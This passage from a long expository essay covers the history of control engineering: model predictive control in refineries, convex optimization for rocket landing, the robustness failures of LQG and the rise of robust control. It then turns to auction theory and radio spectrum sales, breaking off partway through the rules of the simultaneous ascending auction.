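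Shell engineers had independently put a controller of this kind into use in 1973, and Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker published the method in 1979. They did not derive the model from chemistry, which would have cost too much for each plant. They changed one input at a time and recorded what happened. For example, suppose that opening a fuel valve by one unit raises a furnace's temperature by 1 °C after one minute, 3 °C after two and 4 °C from the third minute on. The controller can then predict the effect of any series of moves by adding up the responses. Here it opens the valve by two units and closes it by one unit a minute later:

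| Minutes after the first move | Effect of opening by 2 | Effect of closing by 1 | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 °C | 0 | +2 °C |
| 2 | +6 °C | −1 °C | +5 °C |
| 3 | +8 °C | −3 °C | +5 °C |
| 4 | +8 °C | −4 °C | +4 °C |

The computer uses least squares to find the series of moves whose predicted result is closest to the target. It also penalizes large moves, which makes the controller gentler and more tolerant of model error. It then applies only the first move to the plant.

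Shell's first published version ignored limits on the inputs and outputs. Engineers added them piecemeal, and in 1983 a Shell team restated the whole calculation as a quadratic program, a standard problem in which a quadratic function is minimized within linear limits. Reliable software for solving such problems already existed.

Much of the later development dealt with events that the theory left out. A large disturbance can make it impossible to respect every limit, so the controller needs a ranking of which to give up first. Instruments can also fail. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulated catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, whose oxygen analyser stops working. The controller is left with two temperatures that respond to the inputs in nearly the same way, so steering them separately requires huge adjustments. A supervisory program detects this and controls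 only one of them. With the supervisor switched off, the simulated controller made erratic moves.

By 1999 vendors had reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as five years earlier. The total is only a rough guide, because each vendor decided what counted as an application, but the growth is hard to dispute. Of the applications that vendors classified, 67 percent were in refining. The largest single controller handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs in an olefins plant. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes the method as a standard in various industries since its commercialization in the early 1980s, nearly 20 years after the idea was first published.

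### Stability proofs that came after the product

A controller that plans only a short way ahead can let an error grow, even with a perfect model. Suppose an error *x* doubles at every step unless the input *u* counteracts it, so that the next error is 2*x* + *u*, and the controller minimizes the sum of *x*² + *u*² over the steps it plans. If it plans only one step, the sum includes only the present error, which it cannot change, and the present input, so it applies no input and the error keeps doubling. If it plans two steps, the error stays constant, and if it plans three, the error halves at each step.

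In this example a longer horizon solves the problem, but in a plant with hundreds of variables and limits, it is hard to tell how long the horizon must be. Theorists found a more dependable remedy, which is to add a penalty at the end of the plan for everything that happens afterwards. In the example, the true total penalty for continuing for ever from an error *x* is about 4.24*x*². With that term added, even a one-step plan reduces the error to 38 percent of its previous size at each step.

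For systems with limits, the plan must also end in a region where a simple backup rule can keep the system within those limits. After each step, the controller could follow the rest of its old plan and add one step of the backup rule. The best new plan has a total penalty no higher than that, so the total falls by at least the penalty for the step just taken. Since the total keeps falling but can't drop below zero, the error must shrink toward zero.

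James Rawlings and Kenneth Muske published a stable version of model predictive control for linear systems with limits in 1993, 20 years after Shell's first application. David Mayne, Rawlings and two colleagues reviewed the subject in 2000. Qin and Badgwell found that no commercial product of the time made full use of these results, and that practitioners did not consider stability a serious problem. Practitioners had other questions, such as when a model is good enough to stop testing the plant, or how to find out why a controller is performing badly.

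Their lack of concern was reasonable in a refinery. Most refinery units settle to a steady state if left alone, and the early step-response models could describe only units that do. The controllers typically ran about once a minute, on top of simpler loops that kept working if someone switched the optimizer off. Engineers also tested each design in simulation with deliberate model errors. However, simulation cannot cover every combination of limits, so a proof would still have saved work, and it would have been more necessary for a system that cannot be switched off when it goes wrong.

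### Landing a rocket

A descending rocket is such a system. The first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 has to reach zero speed at exactly zero altitude. Suppose a rocket is falling at 100 m/s and its engine can slow it by 10 m/s every second. It must start the burn at 500 metres. If the engine is 2 percent weaker, the rocket hits the ground at 14 m/s. If it starts the burn 10 metres too high, it stops 10 metres above the ground and begins to rise again, because a large engine cannot easily throttle down to a hover.

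The rocket must also steer to its landing pad after wind blows it off course. Blackmore (2017), in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*, explains that the onboard computer must find a path to the pad in a fraction of a second. The rocket crashes if the computer finds no path, and may run out of propellant if the path is wasteful. Theorists had solved the vertical version in the 1960s, but the three-dimensional problem had no general solution.

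The main obstacle was the engine's minimum thrust. Optimization is fast and reliable when the set of permitted choices is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted choices is also permitted. If the function being minimized is also convex, any plan that is at least as good as all nearby plans is the best overall. But if an engine can only run at 40 to 100 percent of full thrust, the permitted thrusts form a ball with a hole in the middle. This set is not convex, because 40 percent thrust to the left and 40 percent to the right are both permitted, but the point halfway between them, zero thrust, is not.

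Acikmese and Ploen (2007), in *Convex Programming Approach to Powered Descent Guidance for Mars Landing*, removed the hole. If **T** is the thrust, *m* the rocket's mass and α its fuel use per unit of thrust, the original problem requires

$$\rho_1 \le |\mathbf{T}| \le \rho_2, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -\alpha|\mathbf{T}|$$

They introduced an extra variable Γ and solved an easier problem instead:

$$|\mathbf{T}| \le \Gamma, \qquad \rho_1 \le \Gamma \le \rho_2, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -\alpha\Gamma$$

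This describes an imaginary rocket that burns fuel for a thrust of Γ but may push with less. Zero thrust is now permitted, so the set of allowed thrusts no longer has a hole, and a change of variables deals with the changing mass. A real engine cannot push with less thrust than it burns fuel for, but the theorem shows that the best plan never does this. The proof uses Pontryagin's principle. The Hamiltonian contains the term λ<sub>v</sub>·**T**/*m*, which is smallest when **T** points directly against λ<sub>v</sub> and is as large as permitted, so |**T**| = Γ. This argument would fail if λ<sub>v</sub> were zero for a period, but the proof rules that out. The method is called lossless convexification because the easier problem has the same solution as the original.

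The maximum principle was thus used in the proof, and the rocket's computer solves a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem, instead of Pontryagin's equations. As Tech Briefs explains, the algorithm is guaranteed to find the best solution within a maximum number of iterations that designers know in advance. Engineers can therefore check before launch that the computer will finish in time.

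Later work made the method more practical. Blackmore, Açıkmeşe and Scharf's *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization* finds the path that ends closest to the target when a lander cannot reach it. Carson, Açıkmeşe and Blackmore's *Lossless Convexification of Powered-Descent Guidance with Non-Convex Thrust Bound and Pointing Constraints* adds limits on the direction of the thrust. The original theorem treats time as continuous, but a computer plans in separate steps, and *Revisiting Lossless Convexification* (2024) develops guarantees for that case.

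NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the company Masten Space Systems and university partners tested the method on a small rocket called Xombie. According to *Advances in Trajectory Optimization for Space Vehicle Control* (2021), the three-year campaign included seven flights and showed that processors of the kind used in space could run the optimization during flight. In 2012 Xombie flew diverts of 500 and 750 metres.

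*Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (2021) confirms that the Falcon 9 landing algorithm uses convex optimization. Blackmore adds that SpaceX produces its flight code with CVXGEN, a program that writes a fast solver tailored to a particular problem. For a safe landing, at least 99 percent of the possible touchdown points must fall within the landing zone, which requires an accuracy of 10 metres or better on a drone ship and 30 metres or better at Cape Canaveral. Besides the final burn, this accuracy depends on an earlier burn that aims the stage back toward the launch site and on fins that steer it through the atmosphere.

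The 2007 theorem, as it stands, doesn't cover Falcon 9's landing. Its model leaves out air resistance, which is only a small disturbance on Mars. Earth's atmosphere is 100 times as dense, so aerodynamic forces become the main concern. Blackmore calls landing on Earth a very different problem and says only that SpaceX and Blue Origin have shown it can be solved. Falcon 9's record is therefore good evidence for fast onboard convex optimization but weaker evidence for the theorem.

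Published methods for such cases usually solve a series of convex problems. The computer replaces the curved parts of the model with straight-line approximations around a trial path, solves the resulting problem and repeats this around the new path, much as the extended Kalman filter recalculates its slopes. This generally doesn't guarantee finding the best path. *Sequential Convex Programming for 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance* (2025) applies the approach to the rocket's rotation as well as its position. *Submillisecond Sequential Convex Optimization for Powered Landing via Dynamics Condensation and xPIPG* (2026) reduces the calculation time to less than a thousandth of a second.

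Falcon 9 stages were landing within metres of their targets by 2016, at most about nine years after the 2007 theorem. The lag was so short partly because a researcher took the idea with him to SpaceX. Jackson and Pavone (2017) note in *Extreme Engineering* that Blackmore co-invented G-FOLD, a precision-landing algorithm for Mars, before his team at SpaceX landed a booster. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) observe in *Industry Engagement with Control Research* that the best way for a company to acquire research results is often to hire the people who produced them.

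### What engineers say they use

Most industrial control is much simpler than any of this. A PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative, calculates its input from the error *e*, the difference between the target and the measurement:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that have persisted, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer can tune the three constants by trial and error, without writing down a model or a cost function.

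In March 2018, Samad and colleagues surveyed the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control, and 66 of its 77 members replied. The table shows the share of respondents who thought each method had a high impact in practice, and the share who expected it to in the future.

| Method | High impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Building models from data | 65% | 72% |
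| Estimation and filtering | 64% | 63% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control, which allows for model error | 26% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% |
| Adaptive control, which adjusts itself in use | 18% | 44% |
| Game theory | 5% | 17% |

These are opinions about impact, not counts of installations. Many of the committee's members are academics, and those from industry may know little about other sectors. For instance, only 9 percent of respondents from the process industries credited nonlinear control with high impact, compared with 36 percent of those from aerospace. Companies also keep some successful applications secret. Even so, the gap between model predictive control and the three methods below it is large. Samad and colleagues call those three the "crown jewels" of control theory and point out that model predictive control came from industry rather than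 academic research.

PID and model predictive control are more often used together than as alternatives. In a typical refinery, PID loops adjust the valves every second, a predictive controller gives those loops new targets every minute, and slower programs recalculate the most profitable operating point hourly and daily. The IEEE Control Systems Society judges that PID's main impact is technical, and that a significant economic gain usually requires another layer to optimize the targets.

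An industry's economics also affect which control methods its engineers choose. A chemical reactor may make tens of millions of dollars' worth of product a year, which easily pays for an engineer to maintain its controller and correct the model. A carmaker puts the same controller into hundreds of thousands of vehicles and would have to recall them to change it. Aircraft makers must also satisfy safety regulators, and checking a control system can take longer than designing it. Partly for that reason, airliners still fly on PID loops whose constants change with flight conditions, although engineers use more advanced methods to design and test those loops.

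## Why optimal feedback failed on uncertain systems and how it was repaired

Refinery engineers mostly ignored LQG, Kalman's theory of optimal feedback. Aerospace engineers tried it, and some of their first realistic designs behaved badly in simulation. The optimality proof was correct, but it applied only if the designer's model was accurate. From 1975, theorists rebuilt the theory to account for model error.

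### Feedback, gain and margins

A feedback controller measures the result of its last action and uses it to choose the next action. Suppose a submarine is 10 metres too deep. Once a minute, its autopilot moves the fins by the amount that should cancel the whole error, according to its model. If the model is right, the error is gone after a minute. If the fins are 1.5 times as effective as the model assumes, the submarine overshoots by 5 metres, then by 2.5 metres the other way, and settles. If they are 2.2 times as effective, the errors are 10, −12, 14.4 and −17.3 metres, and they keep growing.

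The gain is how much output a given input produces. This autopilot becomes unstable when the true gain is more than twice the assumed one, so its gain margin is a factor of two. An autopilot that corrected only half the error each minute would have a margin of four, but would take longer to reach the right depth when the model was accurate.

The gain margin is one kind of stability margin, a measure of how far a system can depart from its model before feedback makes it unstable. Another is the phase margin, which measures how late corrections can arrive. A phase margin of 60 degrees allows a delay of up to a sixth of a cycle.

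Engineers had used both margins for decades. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes US military specifications that required them in flight control systems to allow for modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear and maintenance mistakes. *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979) describes a gain margin of a factor of two as an almost universal requirement.

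### What LQG promised

LQG stands for linear-quadratic-Gaussian. The model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + Bu + w, \qquad y = Cx + v, \qquad J = \text{average of } \left(x^TQx + u^TRu\right)$$

The controller receives only the noisy measurements *y*. The designer chooses the matrices *Q* and *R* to set the penalties on deviations in the state *x* and on control effort *u*. The best controller uses a Kalman filter to compute an estimate *x̂* of the state, then applies *u* = −*Fx̂*, where *F* is the gain matrix that would be best if the state were known exactly. If the model is right, no controller of any kind has a lower average penalty.

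*The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124* (Athans, 1984) dates the method to 1961, when two pairs of researchers developed it independently. Harvey and colleagues list its apparent advantages as optimal performance, guaranteed stability, coordinated use of many inputs and design by computer. Conventional methods, by contrast, dealt with one feedback loop at a time and relied on the engineer's judgement. Aircraft designers could hope that the new method would bring better handling and less flight testing.

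### The submarine and the fighter

In the early 1970s, Systems Control Inc. did a classified design study for the Trident missile submarine, with Michael Athans of MIT as a consultant. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, report that in simulations of moderately rough seas, the LQG controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly. Athans, who dates his part in the work to 1973, describes a different symptom, in which large disturbances pushed one control surface to its limit and the submarine oscillated for as long as the control surface stayed there.

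A fin at its limit delivers less than the controller commands. If the command is twice what the fin can deliver, the effective gain is halved. Athans realized that nobody knew how large a reduction in gain an optimal design with several inputs could tolerate, so he and his colleagues at MIT decided to find out.

The second trial concerned the F-8C Crusader, a fighter that NASA used to test digital flight control. Because an aircraft responds differently at each speed and altitude, Athans, Greene and colleagues proposed a bank of LQG controllers in *The Stochastic Control of the F-8C Aircraft*, each designed for one of 16 flight conditions. NASA's guidelines ruled out airspeed and altitude sensors, so the computer had to infer the flight condition from how well each controller's Kalman filter predicted the other sensors' readings. It then averaged the controllers' commands, giving more weight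 to those whose filters predicted best.

The team acknowledged in 1975 that the aircraft would never match any of their models. Two sources of data on the same aircraft even gave different values for the matrices. In some simulations, the weight moved to a wrong model after the aircraft had settled, because every filter was predicting well by then. The team still rated overall performance as very good.

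Safonov and Fan call the results disappointing. They quote a 1977 paper on the project, which concluded that the study had exposed theoretical weaknesses and that designers needed common sense to modify the "pure" theory. Athans also became more critical than he had been in 1975, recalling that the averaging scheme did strange things his team could not explain. Of several competing designs for the F-8C, only Honeywell's was flight-tested, and NASA's project monitor had labelled it the most conservative. Some of the trouble clearly came from the averaging scheme, so the F-8C study is weaker evidence against LQG than the submarine study.

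### An accurate model taken for granted

Safonov and Fan attribute both failures to inadequate attention to stability margins. They write that since 1959 theorists had developed elegant methods that guaranteed a stable and even optimal controller if the designer started with a sufficiently accurate model. The methods did not specify how accurate the model had to be. By 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the older methods, in which margins were central.

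Some control theorists had warned of the problem. In his 1963 textbook, Isaac Horowitz treated model accuracy as a main factor in what feedback can achieve. In 1971 Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran objected that LQG did not ensure an adequate margin when several gains changed at once. Athans, a leading advocate of LQG, wrote that same year that the most pressing need concerned modelling inaccuracy. But nobody had yet stated that need as a problem theorists could work on.

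Athans's student P. K. Wong took the first step in 1975 by studying the simpler case in which the controller measures the whole state exactly and needs no filter. He proved that the system stays stable if the gain in any input channel falls by half or rises without limit, even if this happens in all channels at once. Michael Safonov and Athans soon added a phase margin of 60 degrees. These results apply when the cost matrix *R* penalizes each input separately. Lehtomaki and colleagues constructed an example with a different *R* in which the gain margin almost vanishes.

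### A controller with a 1 percent margin

The obvious question was whether any such guarantee survived when a Kalman filter estimated the state. In 1978 John Doyle, a consultant to the engineering company Honeywell, showed that none does. His counterexample has two state variables, one input and one measurement:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_2 + mu + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v$$

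The input gain is *m*, which the designer believes is 1. The measurement noise *v* has variance 1, the disturbance *w* has variance σ, and the cost is the average of *q*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)² + *u*².

The optimal feedback rule is *u* = −*f*(*x̂*<sub>1</sub> + *x̂*<sub>2</sub>), with *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The filter corrects both estimates by *d* times the difference between the actual and expected measurements, with *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ). If *q* and σ are both 60, *f* and *d* are both 10.

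Suppose first that the controller can measure both state variables exactly. The motion of the system then depends on the roots of

$$s^2 + (10m - 2)s + 1$$

A system is stable if every root has a negative real part. Here that requires only that *m* exceed 0.2, so the system stays stable if the true gain is anything above a fifth of the assumed value, even a thousand times that value.

With the filter in the loop, the polynomial becomes

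$$s^4 + 16s^3 + 66s^2 + (200m - 184)s + (101 - 100m)$$

All the coefficients must be positive for the system to be stable. The last one is positive only if *m* is below 1.01. The one before it is positive only if *m* is above 0.92. A true gain more than 1 percent above the assumed value therefore makes the system unstable, and so does one more than 8 percent below it. (The complete stability test is slightly stricter and puts the lower limit at about 7 percent.)

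The filter causes the trouble because it contains its own copy of the model, in which *m* is exactly 1. If the true value is 1.02, the filter mispredicts the effect of every command, and the controller acts on the resulting estimates. Deviations then double about every 16 seconds if the model's unit of time is the second.

The upper margin is small whatever the values of *q* and σ. It is about 6.25 percent in the most favourable case, when both are close to zero, and shrinks to 0.01 percent when both are 9,600, which makes *f* and *d* each 100. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often reduced the penalty on control effort or assumed larger disturbances, hoping to make the design less sensitive, but in his example both changes make it more sensitive.

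With *m* = 1, this controller's average cost is 8,000, the lowest possible, as the optimality theorem guarantees. But the theorem is only about cost on the stated model. Two controllers with nearly the same cost could have very different margins, and the calculation does not account for that difference.

### Buying back the margin

Harvey and colleagues describe a remedy that keeps the LQG calculation. The designer computes the filter as if there were extra noise at the system's input. As this fictitious noise increases, the margins approach those of the controller that measures the whole state, but the estimate becomes less accurate.

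The table shows the effect on Doyle's example, again with *q* and σ set to 60. The first column gives the variance of the fictitious noise, which enters only the equation that contains *u*.

| Fictitious noise | Gain can rise by | Gain can fall by | Average cost if *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 7% | 8,000 |
| 360 | 16% | 36% | 18,800 |
| 17,160 | 65% | 61% | 105,800 |

The third design's cost is 13 times the first's when the model is perfect. But if the true gain is 5 percent too high, the third design's cost remains finite while the optimal design's grows without limit. This example is extreme because the system is unstable without control and the disturbance enters it awkwardly. In less awkward systems, a designer can often get a good margin with a much smaller increase in cost.

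NASA's navigators make a similar tradeoff when they underweight a measurement. Theorists still wanted a way to specify in advance which model errors a controller must tolerate.

### Uncertainty inside the problem

In his 1977 doctoral thesis, Safonov redrew the feedback system as two connected boxes, one containing everything the designer knew and the other containing only the uncertain parts. The designer needed to know only a limit on the size of the uncertain parts.

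The small-gain theorem, which George Zames and Irwin Sandberg developed in the 1960s for nonlinear systems, gives a condition that guarantees such a pair is stable. A signal passes through both boxes in a loop. If their combined amplification is less than 1 at every frequency, the signal shrinks on each trip and dies out.

In Doyle's example, the uncertain box contains the relative error in *m*. The known box amplifies very slow signals by a factor of 100, so the theorem guarantees stability if the error is below 1/100, the same 1 percent limit as before. For the design in the last row of the table, the largest amplification is about 1.64, so an error of up to 61 percent is safe. The error may also vary with frequency, so the test can cover parts of the system that the model leaves out.

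The original theorem gave only a sufficient condition, so a system that failed the test might still be stable. Doyle (1996) explains in *Robust and optimal control* that the new theory, called robust control, made the condition exact for a particular set of errors. If the set contains every error up to a certain size, a system that fails the test is unstable for at least one error in the set.

Systems with several inputs needed another tool. Engineers usually checked one loop at a time and held the others at their nominal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues show how this can mislead, with an example similar to the following system:

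$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -2x_1 - 100x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -2x_2$$

Both deviations die out, and changing the gain of either loop reveals no weakness. But if the model left out a slight effect of the first variable on the second, so that the second equation should include −0.05*x*<sub>1</sub>, the system is unstable. Any such coupling stronger than 0.04 has the same effect.

The smallest singular value of a matrix is the least factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is also the size of the smallest change that could make the matrix singular, meaning that the changed matrix sends some nonzero vector to zero. For the matrix of coefficients above, it is 0.04, exactly the size of the dangerous coupling. Engineers had used the determinant for tests of this kind, but here the determinant is 4, which doesn't show that the matrix is close to singular.

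Harvey and colleagues used singular values to test pitch controllers for the CH-47, a helicopter with two large rotors. Their model left out the delay between a change in blade angle and the resulting force on the aircraft. They estimated the size of this error at each frequency, then designed several controllers with different weights on control effort. Reducing the weight from 9 to 0.09 gave a faster controller that failed the test. That controller was indeed unstable when they added the rotor delay to the model.

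### H-infinity control and structured uncertainty

These tests could check a finished design, but designers wanted a method that produced one. In 1981 Zames proposed choosing the controller that minimizes the largest amplification at any frequency, a quantity called the H-infinity norm. LQG minimizes an average over all frequencies, so it can leave a very high peak if the peak is narrow, as in Doyle's example, where the amplification of 100 affects only very slow signals.

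Designing for the worst frequency also loses some performance, because real disturbances such as wind are usually spread over many frequencies. Doyle concedes that treating disturbances as an adversary would seem misguided by itself, but he and his colleagues accepted this loss in return for a single measure that covered both disturbances and model error.

The first general solution, in 1984, required solving a series of increasingly large matrix equations and often produced very complicated controllers. By 1989 Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis had a much simpler one. Its formulas resemble those of LQG, the method it was meant to replace, and the controller needs no more state variables than the model.

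Singular values can also understate how much error a system can tolerate. If only the two −2s in the two-variable system above are uncertain, each can change by almost 2 before the system becomes unstable, which is 50 times the limit that the smallest singular value gives. In 1982 Doyle introduced the structured singular value, written μ, which counts only the errors that can occur. Its reciprocal is the size of the smallest such error that causes instability. Computing μ exactly is hard in general, so engineers usually calculate upper and lower bounds.

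Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, also counts fundamental limits among the theory's foundations. One of them, a 1945 result by Hendrik Bode, implies that a controller that suppresses disturbances better at some frequencies must do worse at others. Pushing for a faster response can therefore reduce the margin, however well the engineer designs the controller.

Adaptive control had the same weakness. Proofs from the 1970s showed that the standard methods were stable, but Athans's group found that the proofs relied on assumptions that real systems always violate, because every model leaves out some fast behaviour. That behaviour, combined with a persistent disturbance, could make the system unstable.

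### Who paid for the repair

Government agencies with aircraft and ships to control paid for much of this work. NASA supported Athans's group from 1966 to 1984 with a grant that funded 51 doctoral students wholly or partly. Spending under the grant totaled $1.3 million, including some of MIT's own money. After the submarine project, Brian Doolin, who monitored the grant for NASA, encouraged the group to study margins. From the mid-1970s, the Office of Naval Research paid Honeywell for a project whose stated aim was to turn linear optimal control into a practical design method.

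Several people worked in both industry and universities. Gunter Stein of Honeywell became a part-time professor at MIT in 1977. His consultants at Honeywell included Safonov, Doyle and Nils Sandell, all of whom had studied at MIT. In April 1979 Sandell organized a workshop at MIT with the Office of Naval Research for more than 30 specialists, including Horowitz.

Athans believed that universities should leave real applications to industry. His group ran feasibility studies on problems chosen with NASA and used the failures to decide which theory to work on next. This probably helps explain why a usable test for systems with many inputs came only about three years after Wong's thesis.

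### How much LQG changed practice

Critics of LQG, including Doyle, say that it had little effect on practical design, though Doyle calls optimal control as a whole tremendously successful. The Honeywell team wrote in 1979 that, with few exceptions, the promised benefits had not appeared and designers had kept their conventional methods. The team had some interest in describing a large gap between theory and practice, since the Navy was paying it to close one, but Athans, whose group was closely identified with LQG, also described LQG's limitations.

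The optimal feedback rule has generous guaranteed margins, but only if the controller measures every state variable. The F-8C's controller, for instance, had no airspeed sensor. The guarantee also requires the loop's response to decline relatively slowly at high frequencies, and Lehtomaki and colleagues note that the response of physical systems always declines faster. Doyle later called the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

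A better defence is that engineers found uses for LQG once they could check and adjust its margins. In the 1980s Boeing redesigned an autopilot control law for its 767 airliner with modern design methods, flight-tested it and put it into the aircraft. Kaminer, Benson and colleagues used a form of LQG at Boeing to design controls for a NASA research aeroplane (*Design of Integrated Pitch Axis for Autopilot/Autothrottle and Integrated Lateral Axis*, 1990). The critics are right about LQG as theorists first offered it, but it remained useful as a component of later designs.

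Robust control did not spread everywhere either. *Integrated control-system design via generalized LQG (GLQG) theory* states that thirty years of research, including H-infinity theory, had found relatively little practical application. In the 2018 survey of control experts, robust control ranked far below PID and model predictive control.

It is nevertheless an established engineering tool. *Publications by Michael G. Safonov* lists a Robust Control Toolbox that the software company MathWorks published in 1988, about eleven years after Safonov's thesis. The toolbox is still available, and its documentation cites the robustness papers of 1980 and 1981. An engineer can enter a range for each uncertain number, and the program calculates how much of that uncertainty the controller can tolerate and finds a combination of values that would make the controller fail.

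Seiler's recent projects included wind turbines, aircraft with flexible wings and, with the manufacturer Seagate, hard disk drives. Much of this was doctoral research, so these projects show where engineers are trying the theory more than where they depend on it. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Advanced Control Design for Automotive Powertrains* (2019), researchers were still working to introduce robust design methods for car engines and transmissions.

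The designer still has to decide how wrong the model might be. When Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel used H-infinity methods to design an autopilot for a transport aeroplane, most of the engineering effort went into formulating a suitable model. They then had to modify the controller to meet some of the performance requirements.

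## Auction theory and the sale of radio spectrum

Auction theory is a branch of mechanism design, the theory of writing rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. In a sale of radio licences, it has to model companies that read the auction's rules and hire advisers to find ways of profiting from them. An aircraft, by contrast, responds to its autopilot in the same way whether or not anyone has read the design. Performance is usually measured by the seller's revenue or by efficiency, and an efficient auction gives the items to the bidders who value them most.

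### Truthful bids and the winner's curse

William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia University, founded auction theory in 1961. In his second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a company. If the best rival bid is 80, bidding 100 earns a profit of 20, and no other bid can earn more, because the company's own bid doesn't set the price it pays. If the best rival bid is 120, the company could win only by bidding more than 120, and would then lose 20. Bidding 100 is therefore never worse than any other bid, so, as Milgrom points out, the company doesn't need to guess how many rivals it has or what they will bid.

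An ordinary rising auction gives nearly the same result, because the price stops when the second-to-last bidder drops out.

This argument assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them. Oil companies bidding for drilling rights don't know how much oil is there, and each has its own estimate. Robert Wilson of Stanford University began analysing such auctions in the 1960s. Suppose a tract is worth 100 to any company, and each of four companies makes an estimate that may be off by up to 20 in either direction. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the four averages 112. If all four bid their estimates and the winner pays its own bid, it overpays by 12 on average. With nine companies, it overpays by 16. Bidders can avoid this problem, called the winner's curse, by bidding below their estimates.

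Bidders can learn to bid below their estimates of an item's value. *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*, by Banks, Olson and colleagues, reviews laboratory auctions in which inexperienced subjects bid too much and lost money. Experienced subjects, who could also sit out for a small payment, bid below their estimates and made profits.

In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber showed that when bidders' values are linked, an open auction raises on average at least as much as a sealed one, because bidders learn from one another and can bid less cautiously. Suppose a licence is worth the same to three companies, and its true value is the average of their estimates, which are 90, 100 and 110. In a rising auction, the first company drops out at 90 and so reveals its estimate. The second should then drop out at 96.7, which is what the licence would be worth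 if the remaining rival's estimate were also 100. The third company wins and pays 96.7 for a licence worth 100.

Banks and colleagues doubt that this result settles the choice of auction. They write the value of an item to bidder *i* as

$$V_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\,v$$

where *P*<sub>i</sub> is the part specific to that bidder and *v* is the part common to all. Milgrom and Weber took α to be about zero for mineral rights. But oil companies buy and sell reserves of known size, which suggests that the private part matters even there, and nobody has a method for working out α from the facts of an industry. Open bidding also makes collusion easier, so a seller who overestimates the common part may choose the wrong format.

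### Hearings, lotteries and Coase's proposal

For decades the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave radio licences away. It held hearings at which lawyers argued that their clients would make the best use of a frequency, and a contested case could take years.

*Spectrum Auction Design* (Cramton, 2009) traces the idea of selling the licences to a 1959 paper by the economist Ronald Coase. The usual defence of the hearings was that frequencies are scarce, so officials must ration them. Coase replied that land and labour are also scarce, and that people obtain them by paying. When he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked him whether it was all a big joke.

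By 1982 the FCC had so many cellular telephone licences to assign that Congress let it hold lotteries. Hundreds of thousands of applications followed, many from speculators who did not intend to run a telephone company. Winners could resell their licences, so in principle the companies that valued them most could still buy them. But it was still worth taking trouble over the first allocation. Milgrom writes that the market took many years to recover from the fragmented ownership the lotteries created, and that nationwide mobile service came late.

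### New Zealand's second-price sales

New Zealand was the first to try Vickrey's rule on spectrum. In 1990, on the advice of the consulting firm NERA, it sold seven nearly identical television licences in seven separate second-price auctions held at the same time. The table groups the results, which Milgrom reports, by winner:

| Winner | Licences won | Winning bid per licence (thousands of NZ$) | Price paid per licence (thousands of NZ$) |
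|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Network TV | 4 | 1,121 to 2,371 | 401 |
| United Christian Broadcast | 1 | 685 | 401 |
| Totalisator Agency Board | 1 | 401 | 100 |
| BCL | 1 | 255 | 200 |

The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won only one, for NZ$100,000. BCL bid less but paid NZ$200,000, because it had bid on a different licence.

Vickrey's proof covers a single item, or several whose values don't depend on one another. A broadcaster that wanted only one channel could not simply bid its true value. If it bid that much on all seven licences, it might win several, and if it bid on only one, it might choose the one that a richer company wanted. Milgrom notes that Vickrey's rule could easily have been extended to identical licences. Each bidder states what it would pay, the seven highest bids win, and all seven winners pay the eighth-highest bid.

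The prices embarrassed the government more. One company that bid NZ$100,000 for a licence paid NZ$6, and another that bid NZ$7 million paid NZ$5,000. The consultants had forecast revenue of NZ$250 million, but the sales brought in NZ$36 million. A minimum price would have prevented the worst cases. Instead, the government switched to auctions in which winners paid their own bids.

That change hid the winners' profits but did not necessarily raise revenue, because bidders who must pay their own bids will bid less. Suppose two companies' values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. In a second-price auction, they bid their values, so the price is the lower value, which averages 100. In a first-price auction, each company's best strategy is to bid half its value. The higher value averages 200, so the price again averages 100.

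### The simultaneous ascending auction

In 1993 Congress told the FCC, which had never run an auction, to start auctioning licences by July 1994. The law also called for wide participation and "efficient and intensive use" of the spectrum. Evan Kwerel, the staff economist in charge of the design, published a proposal so unusual that telephone companies hired academic consultants to respond to it. He eventually favoured a format based mainly on a proposal by Milgrom and Wilson and a similar one by Preston McAfee.

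In a simultaneous ascending auction, the seller offers many licences at once over repeated rounds of rising bids. The main rules are:

- In each round, companies submit sealed bids on as many licences as they want and are eligible for.
- After the round, the FCC posts the highest bid on each licence. The minimum for the next round is higher by a set step, such as 5 or 10 percent.
- Bidding stays open on every licence until a round passes with no new bid on any of them.
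- A company that withdraws a high bid pays the difference if the licence later sells for less.
- An activity rule limits how much a company can bid for late in the auction if it has not bid for as much earlier.

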